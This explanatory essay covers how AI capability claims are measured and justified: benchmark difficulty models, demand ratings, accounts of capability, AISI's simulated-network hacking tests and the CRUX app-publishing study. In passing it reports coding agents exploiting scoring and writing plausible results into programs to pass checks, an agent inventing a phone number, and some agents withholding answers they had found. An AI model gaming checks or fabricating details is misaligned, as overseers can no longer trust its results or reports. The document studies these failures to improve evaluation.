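Researchers can also estimate difficulty from AI results alone, without timing anyone. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

They fitted all the abilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) at once, choosing the values that best fit 1,324 published and internal scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses this method, with more recent data and rescaled numbers, for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

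Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, and Model B scores 50% on a hard one with a difficulty of 2.5. Solving the formula for ability gives

C = D + ln(score/(1 − score))/α.

Model A's ability is 0 + ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and Model B's is 2.5, so Model B is more capable despite its lower score. If they swapped benchmarks, Model B should score 92% on the easy one and Model A about 43% on the hard one.

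The answer depends on the slopes. If the easy benchmark had a slope of 0.5, a score of 90% would imply an ability of 4.4, and Model A would be well ahead.

### Why benchmarks have to overlap

In this example the difficulties were known. In practice they have to be estimated from the same data as the abilities, which is impossible if no model has been tested on both benchmarks. Adding 5 to both Model B's ability and the hard benchmark's difficulty leaves C − D the same, so the predicted scores don't change, and Model B could be far ahead of Model A or far behind.

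Testing a third model on both benchmarks solves the problem. If it scores 82% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one, the formula puts its ability 1.5 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 2.5 units apart.

The entries in First Proof's October round used newer models than those in June, so no system was scored on both sets of problems. If the organizers had also run one of the June systems on the October problems, its two scores would have given an estimate of the difference in difficulty, though ten problems per round is too few for a precise one.

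An unreliable link between benchmarks can distort the estimated abilities of other models. Suppose the third model had seen the easy benchmark's questions in training and scored 95% instead of 82%. The estimated gap between the benchmarks would grow from 2.5 units to 3.9, and Model B's estimated ability would rise with it, even though Model B's own score had not changed.

Having many links reduces such errors, so Ho and colleagues used only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Even so, about 80% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They also had to choose a zero point for the scale, and they used the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

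### What one number for ability captures

On this scale, GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

Ho and colleagues also compared their abilities with METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models to fit a conversion formula and the rest to test it:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58).

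The correlation was high (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). The formula gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Extending the 0.55-unit trend for 13 months after GPT-5 gives about 27 hours, not far from the working week that METR later reported for GPT-6 Astra.

This is decent evidence that human time and AI results measure much the same thing in these fields. But it doesn't extend to all work, because both scales depend heavily on tasks whose answers software can check.

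A single score also doesn't show where a model is strong. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than their overall ability predicted, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. A developer that publicized only the results from its models' best field could make them look more capable than they are overall.

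When nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, we can't tell from the scores whether it is slightly or far too hard for them. Ho and colleagues thought their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

The harness affects the result too. Epoch AI runs some tests itself under consistent conditions, but many of its scores come from outside sources that used different setups. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's memory features. If that were the only benchmark and its slope were 1, changing the harness would raise the model's estimated ability by 3.7 units, more than three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. An index of many benchmarks would move much less, but the formula has no term to separate the harness's effect from the model's ability.

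### Testing for selective reporting

The same formula can test whether developers publicize the benchmarks on which their models score best. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks, and its model's apparent ability varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.3 units. If the developer publishes only the best five, those results will overstate the model's ability by 0.22 units on average, or almost five months of progress at the usual rate. The other five would understate it by the same amount, so the two halves would differ by 0.44 units.

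Suppose researchers compare many developers' publicized benchmarks with other benchmarks and find an average gap of 0.12 units, which isn't statistically significant. Even if selective reporting caused the whole gap, it would amount to less than three months of progress. This would be mild evidence against the idea that developers generally publicize only benchmarks that greatly exaggerate their models' abilities.

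A gap of 0.12 that isn't statistically significant wouldn't rule out bias. By the usual 5% standard, its margin of error is at least 0.12, so the data would also be compatible with a gap of 0.24, or about five months of progress, and perhaps more. An average over many developers could also hide one that selected its results much more aggressively than the rest.

The test can only use published scores, so it misses a bad result that a company got privately if nobody else ran the benchmark. It also wouldn't detect contamination that raised scores on both groups of benchmarks equally. If a company submits a specially tuned version, as Meta did with Maverick on Chatbot Arena, the score is real but belongs to a different model from the one released.

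A significant gap wouldn't prove bad faith either. A company whose customers mainly write software has good reasons to train its model for coding and to publicize coding benchmarks.

### Rating what each task demands

Researchers can rate how much a task requires of several abilities instead of giving it a single difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, called ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"). It has 18 scales, covering abilities such as attention and logical reasoning as well as knowledge of different subjects. Written descriptions define the levels of each scale, starting from 0 for a task that doesn't need the ability.

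A language model, GPT-4o, used these descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand. The success rate usually falls as the demand rises, in a curve that resembles

P = σ(a(θ − d)),

where d is the level of demand and a is the slope. The model's ability on that scale, θ, is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Each model therefore gets a profile of 18 abilities instead of one number.

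Suppose two benchmarks both require level 3 logical reasoning, but the first needs almost no specialist knowledge and the second needs level 4 knowledge. A model with level 4 reasoning and level 2 knowledge will probably do well on the first and badly on the second. A single difficulty score for each benchmark would show that the second was harder, but not that a model with more knowledge and the same reasoning could pass it.

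The ratings also showed that some benchmarks don't test what their names suggest. For example, a set of civil-service exam questions meant to test logic also required specialist knowledge. Most questions in TimeQA, a test of reasoning about time, were of medium difficulty, so it couldn't distinguish well between two weak models or two strong ones.

To predict results on new tasks, the researchers trained a separate program on the demand ratings and the models' past successes and failures. Its predictions were about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That is impressive for predictions about individual questions, but the figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a program that always predicts success will be 80% accurate without learning anything about difficulty.

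The method has other weak points. An AI rater may misjudge what a question requires, especially if the question is too hard for it. Questions that are demanding in one way also tend to be demanding in others. If the hardest reasoning questions all need specialist knowledge, researchers can't tell from a model's failures whether it lacks reasoning ability or knowledge. The 15 models are also old, so their ability profiles are of little use for judging the leading models of late 2026, though researchers could apply the same ratings to newer ones.

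### Can these methods correct for a developer's choice of tasks?

Suppose a model has a true horizon of two hours on ordinary software tasks. Its developer chooses long, repetitive tasks that take people sixteen hours but are only as hard for AI as ordinary one-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, the model completes 73% of them. Applying METR's formula to the sixteen-hour figure then gives a horizon of 32 hours, sixteen times the true value.

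METR tries to prevent this by excluding work that people could easily split up. A thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The rule wouldn't exclude every task that is slow for people but easy for AI, and human times can't show which tasks those are.

Joint estimation can correct the error if other models have done the same tasks, because they would also score higher than expected and the tasks would get a low difficulty estimate. The correction fails if only the developer's own model has taken the test, because a high score could mean either an able model or an easy test. It also fails if the tasks happen to suit that model and not its rivals, because a single number for ability can't represent strengths on particular kinds of task.

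Demand ratings don't require results from rival models on the new tasks. A rater who sees that a sixteen-hour job involves little reasoning and no specialist knowledge could predict that most models would manage it. But the scales have to include whatever makes the task hard. Scales designed for written questions wouldn't help much in predicting that a robot running LingBot-VLA v2 could open a drawer every time but never put a marker in a holder.

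| Method | Source of the difficulty estimate | If tasks are slow for people but easy for AI | If a kind of task is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human working time | Timed people or expert estimates | Exaggerates ability | Doesn't reveal the gap |
| Joint estimation | Scores of many AI models | Corrects the error if comparable models took the same test | Doesn't reveal the gap |
| Demand ratings | Written scales | Corrects the error if the scales cover what makes the tasks hard | Can reveal some gaps |

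It is harder to correct for a kind of task that the benchmarks leave out, much as Waymo's crash rate on city streets couldn't be reweighted to cover freeways, where it had driven too few miles. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the ECI, but both fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard in Hong's tests. The index can rank them correctly on its benchmarks and still be a poor guide to how well they would do an Epoch AI employee's job.

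The same gap can distort estimates of progress. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models in these fields, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Demand ratings can show that a set of benchmarks has no questions above a certain level on one of the 18 scales. A researcher can then look for harder questions, but until models have tried them, any prediction of how models will do assumes that success falls off at those levels as it does at lower ones. If the benchmarks miss an ability that none of the scales covers, the ratings won't show the gap.

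## What evidence a capability claim needs

A score records what a system did on certain tasks on certain days, even after researchers have adjusted it for difficulty. A capability claim also covers tasks the system hasn't tried. Philosophers and measurement researchers disagree about what justifies inferring a capability from a score.

### Three accounts of capability

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the use of that ability on a particular occasion. An antiques expert who misjudges a vase in poor light still knows how to spot a forgery. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines. A machine that fails a test may have the ability but lack the conditions for using it.

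Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a more exact account. They start from an old philosophical idea that people can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Since it is unclear whether a model tries to do anything, they look instead at the best explanation of its output. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some set of test conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task.

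Evaluators can check whether a correct answer is evidence of a capability by changing the input. The output should change when the difference matters to the task and stay the same otherwise. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer, but it would also answer 57 if the question were 24 + 34, so the answer is no evidence that it can add. Evaluators discard such outputs and calculate the success rate from the rest.

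Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, starts with the claim instead of the model and checks whether the claim matches what was tested. It distinguishes claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from claims about a construct, which they can only infer, such as intelligence. The guide warns that people often use scores on GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support inflated claims about reasoning.

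### The booking agent under each account

Suppose evaluators give the flight-booking agent from the opening example 100 requests. They then repeat the test with a person on hand to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out. These are invented results:

| Outcome | Agent alone | With a person solving CAPTCHAs |
|---|---|---|
| Booked the right flight | 40 | 65 |
| Booked a wrong flight | 15 | 25 |
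| Refused to enter a card number | 10 | 10 |
| Stopped at a CAPTCHA | 35 | 0 |

By Firestone's distinction, the 35 stops are weak evidence of whether the agent can choose and book a flight, so 65% is a better estimate of its competence than 40%. But the distinction doesn't determine which failures to excuse, since a developer could also blame the wrong bookings on a confusing website.

Harding and Sharadin's test excludes the 10 refusals because they weren't attempts to book a flight. Suppose that in another 30 cases the agent booked the first flight on the page, whatever departure time the user had requested. The test excludes all 30, including the half that happened to be right, because changing the requested time would not have changed the booking. Of the remaining 60 requests, the agent got 50 right, or 83%.

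Under Stanford HAI's three questions, the 40%, 65% and 83% results can each support a claim that states the test conditions. "Books the right flight without help 40% of the time" is a claim about a criterion, which the first test measured. "Can plan travel" is closer to a claim about a construct, and flight bookings alone would not be enough to support it, however many were tested.

The accounts differ most on the 15 wrong bookings that came from taking the first flight. Harding and Sharadin's rule does not count them against the model, but a customer would have paid for those tickets. Under this rule, a model that fell back on a shortcut whenever a request was difficult could get a nearly perfect score. Harding and Sharadin partly guard against this by asking evaluators to decide in advance what test they will use to discard outputs, and by warning against claims about models that "try"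 only on a narrow range of tasks. Here the evaluators discarded 40 of 100 outputs, which is a lot.

Harding and Sharadin also describe a narrower kind of ability, specific to how people will use the model. To test it, evaluators hold fixed everything that users can't change. If customers have to use the agent without a helper, the CAPTCHAs stay in the test. Much of the apparent disagreement then disappears, since evaluators are measuring what Stanford HAI would have them claim.

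The accounts also differ on how to treat a single success. Harding and Sharadin point out that a program choosing words at random could, with enormous luck, produce any text, so they require reliability. By their standard, an existence claim (that a system did something once) is not yet a capability claim. They let the required reliability vary with the capability, because even one case of harmful behavior can be a concern.

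Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its trained parameters and treat the harness, the software around it, as part of the conditions. On that view, GPT-6 Astra could already solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 when it scored 62.7%, because the same model did so with a better harness. But they would say that a sufficiently complex harness creates a new model, and they admit that where to draw the line is largely a matter of convention.

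### Why a buyer and a safety tester need different tests

A company deciding whether to buy the booking agent should use the 40% success rate. If each correct booking saves $10 and each failure costs $15 to fix, the agent loses an average of $5 per request at that rate. At 65%, it would appear to earn $1.25 per request, but that excludes the cost of having someone solve the CAPTCHAs.

Someone assessing danger has good reason to prefer tests under favorable conditions, because a person who wants to misuse a model can look for the prompts and tools that suit it, help it past obstacles and try again after a failure. A test under ordinary conditions could miss what the model would do for that person.

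The two possible mistakes also do different amounts of harm. If overlooking a real danger does 100 times as much harm as taking a needless precaution, the precaution is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. Evidence far too weak to justify a purchase can therefore justify a precaution.

### Hacking tests on simulated networks

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also tests whether models can take over simulated company networks without human help. These tests, called cyber ranges, became much harder during 2026.

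| Network | Security | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak, with a planted route in | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak, with a planted route in | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger controls, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra all 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The first two rows are from AISI's tests in the spring, and the last is from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with a security firm and that the UK's National Cyber Security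 Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

In July, AISI noted that its ranges, unlike well-defended real networks, had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy's stronger controls closed part of this gap, but still no security team was watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions two other favorable conditions. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

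Switching off the safeguards makes sense in a test of how dangerous a model is, since people may find ways around them. AISI points out that the result therefore doesn't apply to the public version. The setup error has no such justification. Real networks contain mistakes too, but this one makes it less certain that the model could have broken into the network AISI meant to build.

The missing defenders matter because they can stop an attacker from trying again. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If its chance of success, p, is 0.3 and attempts are independent, ten tries give it a 97% chance of at least one success. Now suppose defenders have a probability d of noticing each failed attempt and shutting the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding, even with unlimited tries, is

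p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

With d = 0.5, the formula gives 46%. It is less reassuring about GPT-6.2 Astra, which never failed, so defenders would have to catch it during its first attempt. Half of its runs took more than 15 hours, so a security team would often have had time to act, but the test can't show whether anyone would have noticed.

Twelve successes in a row imply a success rate of at least 78% on Zero Energy, by the formula for unbroken runs. These successes don't show how the model would do on other networks. AISI treats results from its ranges as weaker evidence than results from its shorter hacking tasks because the ranges cover fewer scenarios, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a model may have the hacking skills but lose track of a long plan.

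Results from another evaluator suggest caution about other targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on challenges involving real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than its predecessor but still failed most of the medium challenges. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not reflect what is difficult for AI.

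NCSC treated the Zero Energy result as a reason to act. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

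Thesis9 stresses that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public model could break into a real company. This is compatible with the NCSC's advice, because Thesis9 warns against a claim about ordinary use, while the NCSC has to decide on precautions before anyone knows how far the result extends.

Many real networks are poorly defended, which weakens another objection critics could raise, that AISI's earlier ranges had too few defenses to be realistic. On November 24 the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of these attacks relied on new weaknesses. Easy ranges may therefore be a fair test of the threat to organizations that neglect basic security. But the attackers often used cheap open models, so their success isn't direct evidence about the models AISI tested.

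### An agent publishes a phone app

Some tasks make poor benchmarks because nobody can specify them exactly or write software to grade them. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues suggest studying an agent closely on one long, real task instead. Their project, CRUX, has 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry.

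In the first CRUX study, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The researchers kept the programming easy because they were more interested in the rest of the job, such as posting a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, and gave it a virtual Mac, an email account and an Apple developer account. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but it could ask for help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

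The team first did two dry runs, without contacting Apple, to find faults in the setup. In the real run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later.

The whole run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost $25. Most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had decided. Someone publishing an app this way could check far less often and spend far less than $1,000. The $1,000 total excludes about eight hours of human work and $50 spent on preparation.

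The agent couldn't find the login details it had been given, and it invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. The researchers discovered the invented number only in a later review. The finished app also had a sound switch that didn't work.

People intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's requirements or faults in the setup, such as a crash that required a restart. The team counted only the help with the login details as avoidable. That is reasonable for a test of the agent's best performance, but a business hoping to leave the agent unattended should count the crash too. Readers can make either count because the team described the interventions.

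The study is strong evidence that an agent could do nearly all the work of publishing a simple app. It is very weak evidence of how often one would succeed, since a single success puts the lower bound on the success rate at only 5%. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run couldn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

Building and submitting another 20 apps would have cost only about $500, but it would have burdened Apple's reviewers with apps nobody wanted. The researchers were worried about this kind of spam and warned Apple four weeks before they published.

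Evaluators should state in advance what they are measuring and what help people may give the agent, then record each intervention. They should also report costs, analyze the agent's logs (step-by-step records of what it did) and publish those logs so that others can look for mistakes.

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, for about $20,000. People disagreed about the result partly because the project's aim was unclear. The compiler was impressive evidence that agents could work productively for a long time, but less impressive as usable software.

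Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train an AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and exploited the scoring instead of solving the task. One of them, Claude Code, succeeded with human guidance. Without a record of that guidance, readers could have mistaken its success for independent work.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are poorly suited to comparing agents, because one agent's results may vary more from run to run than they differ from another agent's.

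### What logs reveal about scores

Logs are useful for ordinary benchmarks too. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an overlapping team, also led by Kapoor, ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The team then used a language model to help search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts and faults.

Some scores overstated what the agents could do. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had come across the benchmark's answers online. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the automatic checks.

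Other scores understated what the model could do. Agents on AssistantBench were instructed not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the information it needed, so its score partly measured how cautiously it interpreted that instruction.

Failures with the same score can differ greatly in seriousness. A web agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details while failing at the task. A buyer would much prefer an agent that declines, but can't identify one from the score.

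Log inspection also misses problems. The team manually checked a sample of the logs that the language model had flagged, which shows how often the flags were wrong but not how many problems the model failed to flag. Publishing the logs lets other people search for different problems.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

Each of the four kinds of claim from the opening example needs different evidence. Zero Energy and CRUX supply some of it:

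| Claim | Evidence needed | Zero Energy | CRUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | One verified success | Strong, apart from the head start | Strong, with the help described |
| Rate | All results from an unselected set of trials | At least 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra on this network | At least 5% |
| Range | Varied held-out tasks | One network | One app |
| Comparison | Equal conditions | Strong between OpenAI's models; no other companies' models tested | None |

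For an existence claim, someone has to verify the outcome itself, such as by checking that the app is in the store. For a rate claim, evaluators should decide in advance how to treat unfinished trials. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record covers only completed runs. It is fair to exclude a run if the test equipment broke, but a run that ends because the model used up its time or money should count as a failure.

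A range claim needs trials on many different tasks, and repeating one task is a poor substitute. Suppose a model's average success rate over all relevant networks is 50%, and its rates on individual networks vary with a standard deviation of τ = 0.3. If evaluators test it on T randomly chosen networks with r runs on each, the standard error of their estimate is

√(τ²/T + σ²/(T × r)),

where σ² is the average variance between runs on the same network, in this case 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Twelve runs on one network give a standard error of 32 percentage points. One run on each of 12 networks reduces it to 14 points. Even a million runs on one network would leave it at 30.

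A claim that compares systems needs the same tasks and scoring for each, ideally with graders who don't know which system they are judging. Equal conditions may also require more than one harness. On a web benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's did better with one called SeeAct. Using only one harness would have favored one company's models, so a fair test would try every model with both. ARC Prize reports results from its two harnesses separately, which serves a similar purpose.

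### Are these standards too expensive or too slow?

Developers can object that AI changes too quickly for careful testing. The Zero Energy network took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. By the time evaluators build 12 such networks, the models they planned to test may be obsolete.

This is a serious objection to requiring thorough evidence for every range claim. It is much weaker for the other claims, because most of Zero Energy's cost went into building it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, November 10 to 13, before its release. Supporting a claim of at least 90% reliability on that network would take 29 successes in a row, which would cost roughly $5,000 at the median price per run.

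Evaluators can also save time by running tests in parallel. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's software spread tests over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluations from weeks to hours. Reporting the number of attempts, the permitted help and the unfinished runs takes almost no extra work, since developers who test carefully already have this information.

Because models improve quickly, a failure soon becomes a poor guide to what newer models can do, while a verified success remains proof that the system did the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, for example, gave no reason to expect that GPT-6 Astra would fail too. Evaluators with limited time should therefore repeat the tests that the best models recently failed before repeating those they passed.

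People who need to act before better evidence arrives can choose steps that would be worthwhile whatever that evidence shows. Fixing security flaws quickly protects a company against human attackers even if AI is less dangerous on other networks than it was on Zero Energy. A buyer can usually wait long enough to try an agent on a few dozen of its own tasks. A developer that lacks the resources to test a wide range of tasks can still publish its result immediately if it limits its claims to what it tested.
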